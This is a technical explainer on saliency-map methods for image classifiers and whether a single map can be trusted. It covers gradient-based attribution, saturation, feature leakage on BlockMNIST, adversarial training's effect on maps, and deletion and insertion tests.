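# Sanity checks for saliency maps, and whether a map can be trusted for a single prediction

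## What a saliency map is and what it is taken to show

A saliency map is a heat map of a single input to a machine-learning model, usually an image. Each pixel gets a score for how much it supposedly mattered to the model's prediction, and the pixels with the highest scores appear brightest. Saliency maps are the image case of feature attribution, which scores the features of an input, such as pixels, words or entries in a patient's record. They are also post-hoc explanations, which means they are computed after training for a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable.

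Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the practical appeal of saliency maps with a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan. A doctor who could see which part of the image led to the result could judge where the model is weak and compensate. That only works if the map is right about this scan. Some popular methods have failed tests that look easy, and researchers still disagree about what passing would prove about the map for one particular image.

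### Classifiers, logits and the input gradient

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …), one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Saliency methods usually start from the logit, because a class's probability can rise just because the logits of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which brought gradient maps to large image classifiers, makes this point about a related technique.

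Let S(x) be the logit of the class to be explained. The input gradient is the list of slopes ∂S/∂x₁, ∂S/∂x₂ and so on. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes as one number in the input increases and the others stay fixed. If the slope is 2, raising that number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. Training also uses gradients, but they are taken with respect to the model's weights, the numbers it learns; here the weights stay fixed and the input varies. One backward pass through the network (backpropagation) computes all the slopes at once, so gradient maps take very little compute.

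Most of these networks contain many ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units computes a function made of linear pieces, and its slopes can change abruptly where the pieces meet.

### How the main methods compute their scores

The **gradient map** scores each pixel by the size of its slope:

|∂S/∂xᵢ|

For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues take each pixel's largest absolute slope across the colour channels. They reason that the size of a weight in a linear model gives the importance of its pixel, and that a deep network is roughly linear near any given image.

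**Gradient × input** multiplies the slope by the pixel's value:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, justify multiplying the gradient by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. But Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that where black is coded as 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises it.

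**Integrated Gradients** adds up slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + t(x − x′) dt

The plain gradient with respect to a feature can be zero at the input x even though the feature changed the output between the baseline x′ and x. Sundararajan and colleagues designed their method to fix this. It satisfies completeness, which means that the scores sum to S(x) − S(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

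**SmoothGrad** averages the maps M of n noisy copies of the image:

(1/n) Σ M(x + noise), with the noise drawn from a normal distribution

The motivation for averaging is that slopes fluctuate sharply at small scales. When Smilkov and colleagues shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, the network's answer stayed correct throughout, but the slopes for a single pixel changed significantly. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than about 50 copies made little difference. The drawback, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is that the average of the signed slopes is exactly the gradient of a different function, the logit averaged over the noise.

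**Grad-CAM** leaves the pixels and works inside a convolutional network, one that slides small learned filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations Aₖ that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the logit over each grid of Z positions to get a weight cₖ, then adds up the weighted grids and discards negative totals:

cₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ (summed over positions), map = ReLU(Σ cₖAₖ)

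Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to best balance class-level content and spatial detail. The resulting map is coarse, with only 14 × 14 cells for the networks VGG and AlexNet.

**Guided backpropagation** changes the backward pass itself. At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation hands on the arriving slope g if the unit was active and hands on zero otherwise. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced a variant with a second condition:

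hand on g if the unit was active and g > 0, otherwise hand on 0

Guided backpropagation aims to keep only the signals that push the class score up. The resulting map is no longer the gradient of the model, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that it cannot show negative influence on the output. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, to get fine detail that still depends on the class.

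**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, who wanted to decompose a decision into the contributions of single pixels. It starts with the output score as the total "relevance" and divides it among the units one layer down, in proportion to what each unit fed in, until it reaches the pixels:

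Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times its weight to unit j

Each layer passes on the same total. The division becomes unstable when a denominator is close to zero, so a common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator. On ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added inside each unit), this variant amounts to gradient × input under a different name.

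### A linear model worked through

The function f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ equals 2 − 3 = −1 at the input (1, 3). The second row of the table shows the same calculation at (3, 1).

| Input | f(x) | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | −1 | (2, −1) | (2, −3) | (2, −3) | (0, −3) |
| (3, 1) | 5 | (2, −1) | (6, −1) | (6, −1) | (4, −1) |

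The gradient is (2, −1) at both inputs and would be the same at any other, so it describes the model and gives no information about the particular input. SmoothGrad also gives (2, −1), because it averages identical gradients. Gradient × input does depend on the input. At (1, 3), it ranks x₂ above x₁ by absolute size, while the gradient ranks x₁ above x₂.

For Integrated Gradients, the slope is constant along the path, so the integral is the weight wᵢ and each score is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)wᵢ. With a zero baseline, these scores equal gradient × input. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ scores 0 at the input (1, 3) because it equals its baseline value. Completeness holds for both baselines. The scores (2, −3) sum to −1, which is f(1, 3) − f(0, 0), and the scores (0, −3) sum to −3, which is f(1, 3) − f(1, 0).

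*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) instead gives (x − x′) times w/2. The extra half is an error, because the derivation puts w·t inside the integral where the slope is w. With the half, the scores at (1, 3) would be (1, −1.5), which sum to −0.5 when the true difference is −1, so completeness would fail. The error is in a side calculation and does not affect the paper's experiments.

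A single kink in the function can make the methods disagree much more. Sundararajan and colleagues use f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient × input both give the only feature a score of zero. Integrated Gradients from the baseline 0 gives it 2 × ½ = 1, the full difference between f(2) and f(0), because the slope is 1 along the first half of the path.

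### Three readings of a map

A person who sees a bright patch on a saliency map may conclude that a small change there would alter the score, that this part of the image produced the prediction, or that it is evidence that the label is correct. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different support.

The gradient supports the claim about small changes by definition, provided the changes are small enough. Because slopes can differ sharply between two images that look the same, this guarantee may not cover any change a person would care about. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to gradient methods. They argue that people usually want to know what would happen if a feature were gone or very different, and the gradient answers that only if the model is close to linear over the whole distance. Someone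 given a finished model may have no way to find out whether it is.

Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and LRP are meant to show how much each feature contributed to producing the output. They divide credit among the features, which requires comparing the input with a baseline. Sarpong and Commey work through f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. Against (1, 0), it gives all the credit to x₂. The model and prediction are the same, and both answers are correct, because the first compares the input with having neither feature and the second compares it with having only x₁. A heat map shows one number per pixel and usually doesn't show the baseline. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify a further assumption behind heat maps, that the parts of an input contribute independently, which a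 product of two features violates.

Wang and colleagues point out that completeness supplies a single equation for as many unknowns as there are features, so infinitely many sets of scores satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂, evaluated at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the whole output. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every order in which the features could be switched on, splits the credit evenly. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

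The claim that the highlighted pixels are good evidence for the answer is about the world, and no calculation on the model alone can establish it. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map that highlighted the snow would describe that model correctly, even though snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu, who likewise distinguishes accurately describing how a model makes a decision from giving true grounds for the answer.

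Simonyan and colleagues made an early move from one reading to another. They wrote that a large slope marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and in the next sentence that one can expect such pixels to correspond to the object's location. They had some evidence for the second statement. Boxes drawn from their maps, after a colour-segmentation step, located objects with a 46.4 per cent error rate in a 2013 competition, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, although their network had never trained on object positions. So slopes do tend to be larger around the object, but this doesn't show that the pixels with the largest slopes are the ones the prediction depends on. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) calls the assumption that they are Assumption (A).

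### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction, and plausible ones, which people find convincing. A map can be one without the other. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the speckle in raw gradient maps may be faithful, since pixels scattered across the image could be central to the network's decision. A map that neatly outlines an animal could look convincing without reflecting how the network reached its prediction.

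Saliency maps can look right for reasons unrelated to the model. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so an edge between black and white in the photograph can appear in the map even where the gradient has no edge. Adebayo and colleagues compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no model, and found the resemblance striking. They proposed randomisation tests, which scramble a model's weights or its training labels, because they could not distinguish the maps from the edge detector's output by eye.

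The way researchers have chosen between methods adds to the problem. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, so they followed earlier work and inspected the maps for 200 random images by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. SmoothGrad did well, which is evidence that its maps are plausible. The smoother maps may also be more faithful to the model, but the comparison did not test that.

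Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, since people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need one. In their view, better human performance with an explanation does not show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights were related to the model's reasoning.

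Checking a map against the object's known position has a similar problem, because a model may legitimately use the surroundings. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, an image of a cabbage butterfly, the map also highlights the leaf. Either the network relied on the leaf or the method credited it wrongly, and the map looks the same in both cases. They report that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the method, so they turned to axioms such as completeness.

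Madsen and colleagues give a more workable definition, in which scores are faithful if they predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance, and if training prepared the model for that kind of intervention. We can test the first condition on the examples above. In the linear model at (1, 3), the gradient × input score of −3 for x₂ correctly predicts that setting x₂ to zero will raise the output by 3, from −1 to 2. In the function that flattens out, the score of zero at x = 2 predicts that setting x to zero will not change the output, but the output falls from 1 to 0.

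### Why an average does not settle a single case

The flattening function also shows why a method's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a single map is right. Gradient × input is exactly right for inputs between 0 and 1 and completely wrong above 1. If 95 of every 100 inputs lie between 0 and 1, the method is right 95 per cent of the time, but that figure is useless to someone holding the explanation at x = 2. The method fails on every input where the output has reached its maximum, and those are quite possibly the predictions people most want explained.

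In real networks, the quality of a map seems to depend on the image. Smilkov and colleagues found that the ideal noise level varied between inputs. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps on some of their images and failed on others, especially those with a uniform background. They judged the maps by eye, so these results show only that how good the maps look varies from image to image.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that some failures are unavoidable, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so the two will differ for some inputs. They conclude that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and that counterexamples are too easy to find to be worth much. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, whether for a given model and task, a region of similar inputs, or a single input. On this view, neither a counterexample on another input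 nor a good average score shows whether the map for a particular input is faithful.

Someone relying on a single map needs to check it at the input it explains. For the flattening function, they can simply change x from 2 to 0 and watch the output. For a photograph, they have to remove pixels, and the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score could drop for that reason alone.

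## The assumption that large gradients mark what matters

Gradient maps rest on an assumption that researchers long left unstated. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, by Harshay Shah, Prateek Jain and Praneeth Netrapalli, states it in a testable form. Assumption (A) is that features whose input gradients are larger in magnitude are more relevant to the model's prediction. The assumption concerns only how features rank, so it can hold even if the scores themselves are far off. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation also build on input gradients, and Shah and colleagues argue that such methods depend on some version of the assumption.

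### From slope to importance

Someone who explains a prediction by pointing to the bright pixels of a gradient map is reasoning roughly like this:

1. The input gradient gives the effect on the logit of a tiny change to each pixel.
2. A pixel is important to the prediction if a tiny change to it has a large effect.
3. So the bright pixels explain this prediction.

By definition, a large gradient means that a small change to an input feature would change the output a lot. The weak point is inferring that the feature is therefore important. Simonyan and colleagues argued for this inference from the case of a linear model.

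But importance is ambiguous even in a linear model. In the earlier example, the gradient and gradient × input ranked the two features in opposite orders at (1, 3). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats the two methods as doing different tasks, with the gradient giving a local attribution (the effect of tiny changes) and gradient × input giving a global one (a feature's effect relative to a baseline). In a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline converts the local attribution into the global one exactly, but this conversion doesn't work for a curved function.

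### Saturation

A nonlinear function can have a tiny slope at the inputs where a feature has had its largest effect, as the earlier example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) showed. Sarpong and Commey give a smooth version, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, while the slope, 5e^(−5x), falls from 5 to 0.034. This flattening is called saturation. At x = 1, Gradient × input also gives 0.034, while Integrated Gradients gives the full 0.993.

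Assumption (A) is only about how features compare, so a small slope alone doesn't violate it. The ranking goes wrong when a second feature has a weak but steady effect. For example, take g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − e^(−5x₁) + 0.1x₂ at the input (1, 1). The slopes in x₁ and x₂ are 0.034 and 0.1, so a gradient map shows x₂ about three times as bright as x₁. But setting x₁ to zero would lower the output by 0.993, compared with only 0.1 for x₂.

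Saturation is common in at least one large image classifier, the convolutional network Inception. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier paper by the inventors of Integrated Gradients, scaled the pixels of thirty random photographs from black up to full intensity and recorded the network's softmax output for its top class at each step. For most of the photographs, the output levelled off at about a fifth of full intensity. Some levelling off is expected because the softmax flattens as it approaches 1, but the output also levelled off for images whose final score was well below 1, where the softmax is a less obvious explanation.

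Integrated Gradients seems to avoid saturation only partly. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) splits the path from the baseline into one part where the output is still rising and another where it has levelled off, and computes a separate map from each. Across 2,500 ImageNet images, the full map resembled the map from the flat part more closely than the one from the rising part, and the flat-part maps looked substantially noisier. Completeness doesn't prevent this because it fixes only the sum of the scores, and large positive and negative slopes can cancel in the sum while still making the map noisy.

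### BlockMNIST

Saturation makes important pixels too dark. Shah and colleagues found the opposite error, bright pixels where there is no evidence. To show this, they needed images in which the location of the evidence was known, so they built BlockMNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has two 28 × 28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square with two diagonals and is unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The design imitates ordinary photographs, in which objects appear in different places and backgrounds contain edges and lines that resemble parts of objects but don't indicate the class.

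The researchers trained a multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of fully connected layers) and ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network. Accuracy on test images was 99.99 per cent. The null block contains no information about the label, so the networks must have used the digit to reach that accuracy. When the researchers set every pixel of the null block to zero, the predictions stayed the same for almost every image. Yet the gradient maps of both networks highlighted both blocks. If Assumption (A) held, they would have highlighted only the digit.

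Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps were highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, which they called feature leakage. They tested this with a control dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the top block. Networks trained on it had gradient maps that highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block. The null block has the same square and diagonals in both datasets, so the drawing alone does not produce large gradients. The datasets differ in whether a digit could have been in that position.

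The result held when the researchers replaced the digits 0 and 1 with 2 and 4, with 3 and 7, and with all ten digits. The bright null block seems unlikely to be left over from the networks' random initial weights, because the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and were uncorrelated with them.

Fixing the digit's position can make such a difference because convolutional networks learn position, even though they use the same filters everywhere. After training on BlockMNIST-Top, the networks classified every test image of that kind correctly, but they were right only about 55 per cent of the time when the digit was at the bottom, barely better than guessing.

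### Why training produces leakage

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version of the dataset. An input consists of d blocks of numbers, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal, a fixed pattern multiplied by y. Every block also contains noise, whose size η must be less than 1/(10d).

The classifier is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinitely many units. Chizat and Bach had shown that if gradient descent converges on such a network, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which makes the worst-case score for the correct label as high as possible for a given total size of weights. According to Theorem 1, there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient, for every input, has the same non-zero size on every block in the first half and is zero on every block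 in the second half.

In the classifier that the proof constructs, the hidden units add up the signal pattern over the whole first half of the input, so the score depends only on that total. The gradient therefore points in the same direction for every input and gives equal weight to every block where the signal can occur. Blocks where the signal never occurs get no weight, but the gradient doesn't show which of the possible blocks contains the signal in a particular input.

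Shah and colleagues compare the second half of the input to BlockMNIST's null block. But the digit could have appeared in the null block's position, so the null block is more like a block in the first half that happens to be empty. The second half more closely resembles the bottom of BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit never appears and the map is also dark.

The theorem shows that such a max-margin classifier exists, but not that it is the only one. It assumes that gradient descent converges, and it covers a single hidden layer of infinite width rather than a network like ResNet18. It also covers only unusually simple data, in which adding up all the positions is enough to get every label right. But in experiments on finite networks with 10,000 hidden units and five possible signal positions, ordinary training gave all five positions equal gradient, as the theorem predicts.

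### An illustration with five coordinates

The same effect can be checked by hand. Suppose an input has five coordinates, all of them zero except one, which is +1 or −1 and gives the label. Two classifiers are:

Sum: f(x) = Σxᵢ

Threshold: h(x) = Σ[relu(xᵢ − 0.5) − relu(−xᵢ − 0.5)]

In the threshold classifier, a coordinate contributes only when it is more than 0.5 away from zero. Both classifiers predict the label from the sign of the output and are right for all ten possible inputs. The table gives their values at (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

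| | Sum | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Gradient × input | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| Lowest output if each coordinate can change by up to 0.35 | −0.75 | 0.15 |

The gradient of the sum is 1 at every coordinate, although four of the five contain no signal. The gradient of the threshold classifier is 1 on the signal and 0 elsewhere. Assumption (A) therefore fails for the sum and holds for the threshold classifier, even though the two make identical predictions on the data.

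Ordinary training would favour the sum. A network can compute it with one pair of hidden units for all five positions, but the threshold classifier needs a separate pair for each. With weights scaled as in Theorem 1, the summing network has a margin of about 0.20, compared with about 0.02 for the threshold network.

### Whether other methods escape

Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients both give the right answer for the sum classifier, but only because the empty coordinates are exactly zero, and multiplying by zero removes a leaked gradient of any size. Suppose each empty coordinate contained a constant 0.1, standing in for the square in the null block. The output at the example input would be 1.4, and the prediction would still be right, but both methods would give each empty coordinate a score of 0.1. This score correctly measures how much the output would fall if that coordinate were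 set to zero, but it is misleading as an explanation of the predicted label, which would not change if all four were set to zero.

The square in BlockMNIST is not black either, and Integrated Gradients did leak there. Shah and colleagues tested it along with LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. On ordinarily trained networks, all five methods highlighted the null block as well as the digit, and LRP on ResNet18 sometimes highlighted only the null block. When the digit was always at the top, the methods generally stopped highlighting the null block, though LRP on ResNet18 still did. Plain gradient × input was not among the five, but the ε-rule version of LRP is equivalent to it on some networks.

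The occlusion result casts some doubt on the claim that leakage is purely a fault of the maps. Occlusion uses no gradients, so if it highlights the null block, covering part of that block must change the output. When the researchers blanked the whole block earlier, they checked the predictions, but a logit can change a good deal without changing the predicted class. Covering only part of the block might also leave something that looks more like a piece of a digit. So the networks probably respond to the null block to some extent, even though it almost never decides the class.

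Later researchers have treated leakage as a fault in the model. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, describe it as a network's reliance on irrelevant features. They measured it as the square root of the sum of squared Integrated Gradients scores in the null block, averaged over images. An ordinarily trained network scored 3.657, where zero would mean no leakage. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports a similar score, 3.597, for a network with 99.17 per cent accuracy. Editing that network using a single cleaned example reduced leakage markedly with little or no loss of accuracy. If editing the network can reduce leakage, at least part of what the maps show is a property of the network.

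### What adversarial training changes

Each step of adversarial training searches for the change to an image, within a fixed size limit, that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered image. On BlockMNIST, the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. When Shah and colleagues retrained models on partly masked photographs, adversarially trained networks also satisfied Assumption (A) much better than ordinary ones.

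The five-coordinate example shows why this might happen. Suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε. The worst attack pushes each coordinate in whichever direction hurts, so to a first approximation it lowers the correct score by

ε × Σ|∂S/∂xᵢ|

This comes to 5ε for the sum and ε for the threshold classifier. At ε = 0.35, the sum falls from 1 to −0.75 and the prediction flips, while the threshold classifier falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and is still right. The sum fails once ε exceeds 0.2, but the threshold classifier withstands anything below 0.5. No classifier could do better, because changes of 0.5 can turn both (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0, 0), which have opposite labels, into (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0). Each unnecessary slope lets the attacker change the output through another coordinate, and in this example the unnecessary slopes are exactly the leaked ones.

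In the experiment that the example imitates, a network trained to withstand changes of 0.35 per coordinate highlighted only the signal. Shah and colleagues could not prove that adversarial training leads to this result. They conjecture that it produces a classifier much like the threshold classifier, with hidden units that each respond to a single coordinate above a cutoff. They prove that the gradient of such a classifier highlights the signal. When they trained a network with 50,000 hidden units, the most influential units were indeed each aligned with a single coordinate, and most of the units had a cutoff.

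*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general theorem for networks with one hidden layer, as the number of units and training examples grows and the attack budget shrinks to zero. Training selects, from among the classifiers with the lowest possible error, one that minimises a combination of the network's complexity and the average of Σ|∂S/∂xᵢ| over the data. Penalising a sum of absolute values tends to push many of its terms to zero, so the resulting gradients are sparse. The theorem is about a variant of adversarial training, but the variant and ordinary adversarial training gave very similar results in experiments. In deep networks, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, adversarial training also reduced the sum of absolute slopes and increased sparsity, even with budgets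 small enough to leave accuracy about the same.

However, sparsity can't be the whole explanation for the clean BlockMNIST maps. The penalty on absolute slopes comes from attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately. Lunk and colleagues found no increase in one standard measure of sparsity when the attack instead limited the total Euclidean size of the change. But Shah and colleagues used this Euclidean kind of attack to train the networks with clean maps in their main BlockMNIST experiment. The datasets differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a map can stop leaking for reasons other than becoming sparse.

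Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a different explanation. They divide an image into a signal, which is informative about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of it. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities, lie entirely within the signal. They hypothesize that robust training brings a real network closer to this ideal. Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but the network still has to classify the training images, so it stays sensitive to the signal and loses the rest of its sensitivity. They support this last step with experiments. They also find that too much robustness affects both accuracy and the quality of the gradients. They acknowledge that the division into signal and distractor breaks down for large collections of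 varied images, where the background is often informative about the class.

### Robustness alone does not remove leakage

Yang and colleagues trained networks on BlockMNIST in several ways and compared the networks' leakage with their accuracy under attack. The table shows five of these training methods. FGSM and PGD are forms of adversarial training. FGSM alters images in a single gradient step, while PGD takes repeated steps from a random starting point. The gradient penalty directly penalizes large input gradients, and the density penalty is Yang and colleagues' own method.

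| Training | Leakage | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy, Euclidean attack (%) | Accuracy, per-pixel attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12 | 73.57 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56 | 83.46 | 21.14 |
| FGSM | 3.324 | 99.02 | 87.48 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 2.313 | 98.97 | 92.75 | 28.05 |
| Density penalty | 2.259 | 93.05 | 85.41 | 29.36 |

The gradient penalty made the network considerably more robust to both kinds of attack but reduced leakage by only about 5 per cent. Even PGD, the usual form of adversarial training, removed only a little over a third of it. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness is not enough to suppress leakage. Their explanation is that the gradient penalty and FGSM smooth the score of one class at a time and so do not address the null block's effect on other classes. The density penalty applies to all classes together.

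The leakage measure does not compare the null block with the digit, so a network whose logits were all half as large would score half as much leakage with an identical-looking map. The figures therefore don't measure how visible the remaining leakage would be in a heat map, and they are compatible with the clean-looking maps that Shah and colleagues obtained from robust networks.

Adversarial training also has drawbacks. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets. Adversarial training made the gradient maps sparser and less sensitive to noise added to the image. But it lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3 to 70.8 per cent on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It also made the maps less stable by a measure that compares the change in a map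 with the change in the logits.

In a study by Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training did much more for the plausibility of plain gradient maps than for their measured faithfulness. On a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures the damage to the model's accuracy, the score went from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and stayed at 0.13 on ImageNette. The researchers also showed gradient maps from the first two datasets to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' agreement that the map made them trust the classification rose from 2.02 for ordinary networks to 3.08 for adversarially trained ones.

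Even where adversarial training produces better maps, they are maps of a different model. Maps of a robust network trained afterwards can't explain a prediction that an ordinary network has already made, because the two networks may use different features.

### What the gradient gets right

The gradient is still correct. In the sum classifier, raising an empty coordinate by 0.01 raises the output by exactly 0.01, as its slope of 1 implies. Shah and colleagues partly accept this defence. They say the leaked gradient reflects counterfactual changes, meaning changes that would matter if someone made them, and they call the phenomenon natural in hindsight. But they object that people use feature attribution to find the parts of a given image that were most relevant to the prediction. Someone who saw the null block highlighted would easily conclude that it was one of those parts.

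*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, for functions made of linear pieces, a saliency map cannot in general be both complete and local in the way the gradient is. Within one linear piece, a local map must give the same scores at every input, because the slopes are the same throughout. But the total of a complete map must change with the output, which varies from one input to the next. Other maps that are local in this way therefore generally fail to divide up the credit for a prediction, just as the gradient does.

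Local sensitivity is sometimes the right thing to know. Someone worried about tampering would want the map to highlight the null block if a few strokes drawn there could change the score. But it is a mistake to read the same map as showing what the prediction was based on. In the sum classifier, the gradient map is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for all ten inputs, so it doesn't show which coordinate determined the label. Setting the coordinates to zero one at a time does. At (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), zeroing the third coordinate lowers the output from 1 to 0, while zeroing any of the others leaves it unchanged.

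## Whether removing the highlighted pixels changes the prediction

Removal tests treat part of an image as important if the model's output changes when that part is gone. For a set of pixels R, the importance is the drop in the logit, or in the class probability:

S(x) − S(x with the pixels in R replaced)

Zeroing one coordinate at a time was a test of this kind, and it revealed the signal in the five-coordinate example. Photographs are harder to test because a removed pixel must be replaced with some value. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to represent an absent feature: give it a fixed reference value such as black, average the output over values drawn from a reference distribution, or average only over values that are likely given the rest of the input. The choice can determine the test's result. For example, if the pixels of a dog's ear are replaced with whatever usually appears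 at that spot on a dog's head, the image will still have an ear there, so the prediction will hardly change and the ear will seem unimportant.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, popularised a test called deletion:

1. Rank the pixels of the image from highest to lowest score on the map.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a constant value and record the model's probability for the class it first predicted.
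3. Replace more pixels in the same order, recording the probability each time, until none of the original image is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

If the map is good, deleting the pixels it ranks highest should make the probability drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. The companion test, insertion, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

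The area under the deletion curve is the curve's average height, so it does not show how many pixels must be removed before the prediction changes. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes an image of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27, and interprets this as meaning that about 27 per cent of the pixels must be removed before the model no longer detects the albatross at all. That would be right if the probability stayed at 1 until that point and then fell straight to 0, but a probability that dropped to 0.27 at once and stayed there would give the same area. The curve itself is more informative because it shows when the probability falls.

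Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human opinion, unlike a comparison with boxes drawn around objects. But the deletion test favours some methods. RISE, which they were proposing, builds its maps by darkening random parts of the image and averaging the masks, weighted by the resulting probability. This procedure is close to what the test measures.

### Masked images are unfamiliar

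Sundararajan and colleagues warn that removing the highlighted pixels may lower the predicted probability only because the masked image is unlike anything in the training data. The mask can also introduce false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the restored region of an otherwise blank image is oval, the model may classify the image as a balloon.

Blurring reduces this problem because it adds no sharp edges, and the insertion test uses it. Blurring didn't work for deletion because a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the deletion test uses constant values instead. "Removed" therefore means different things in the two tests.

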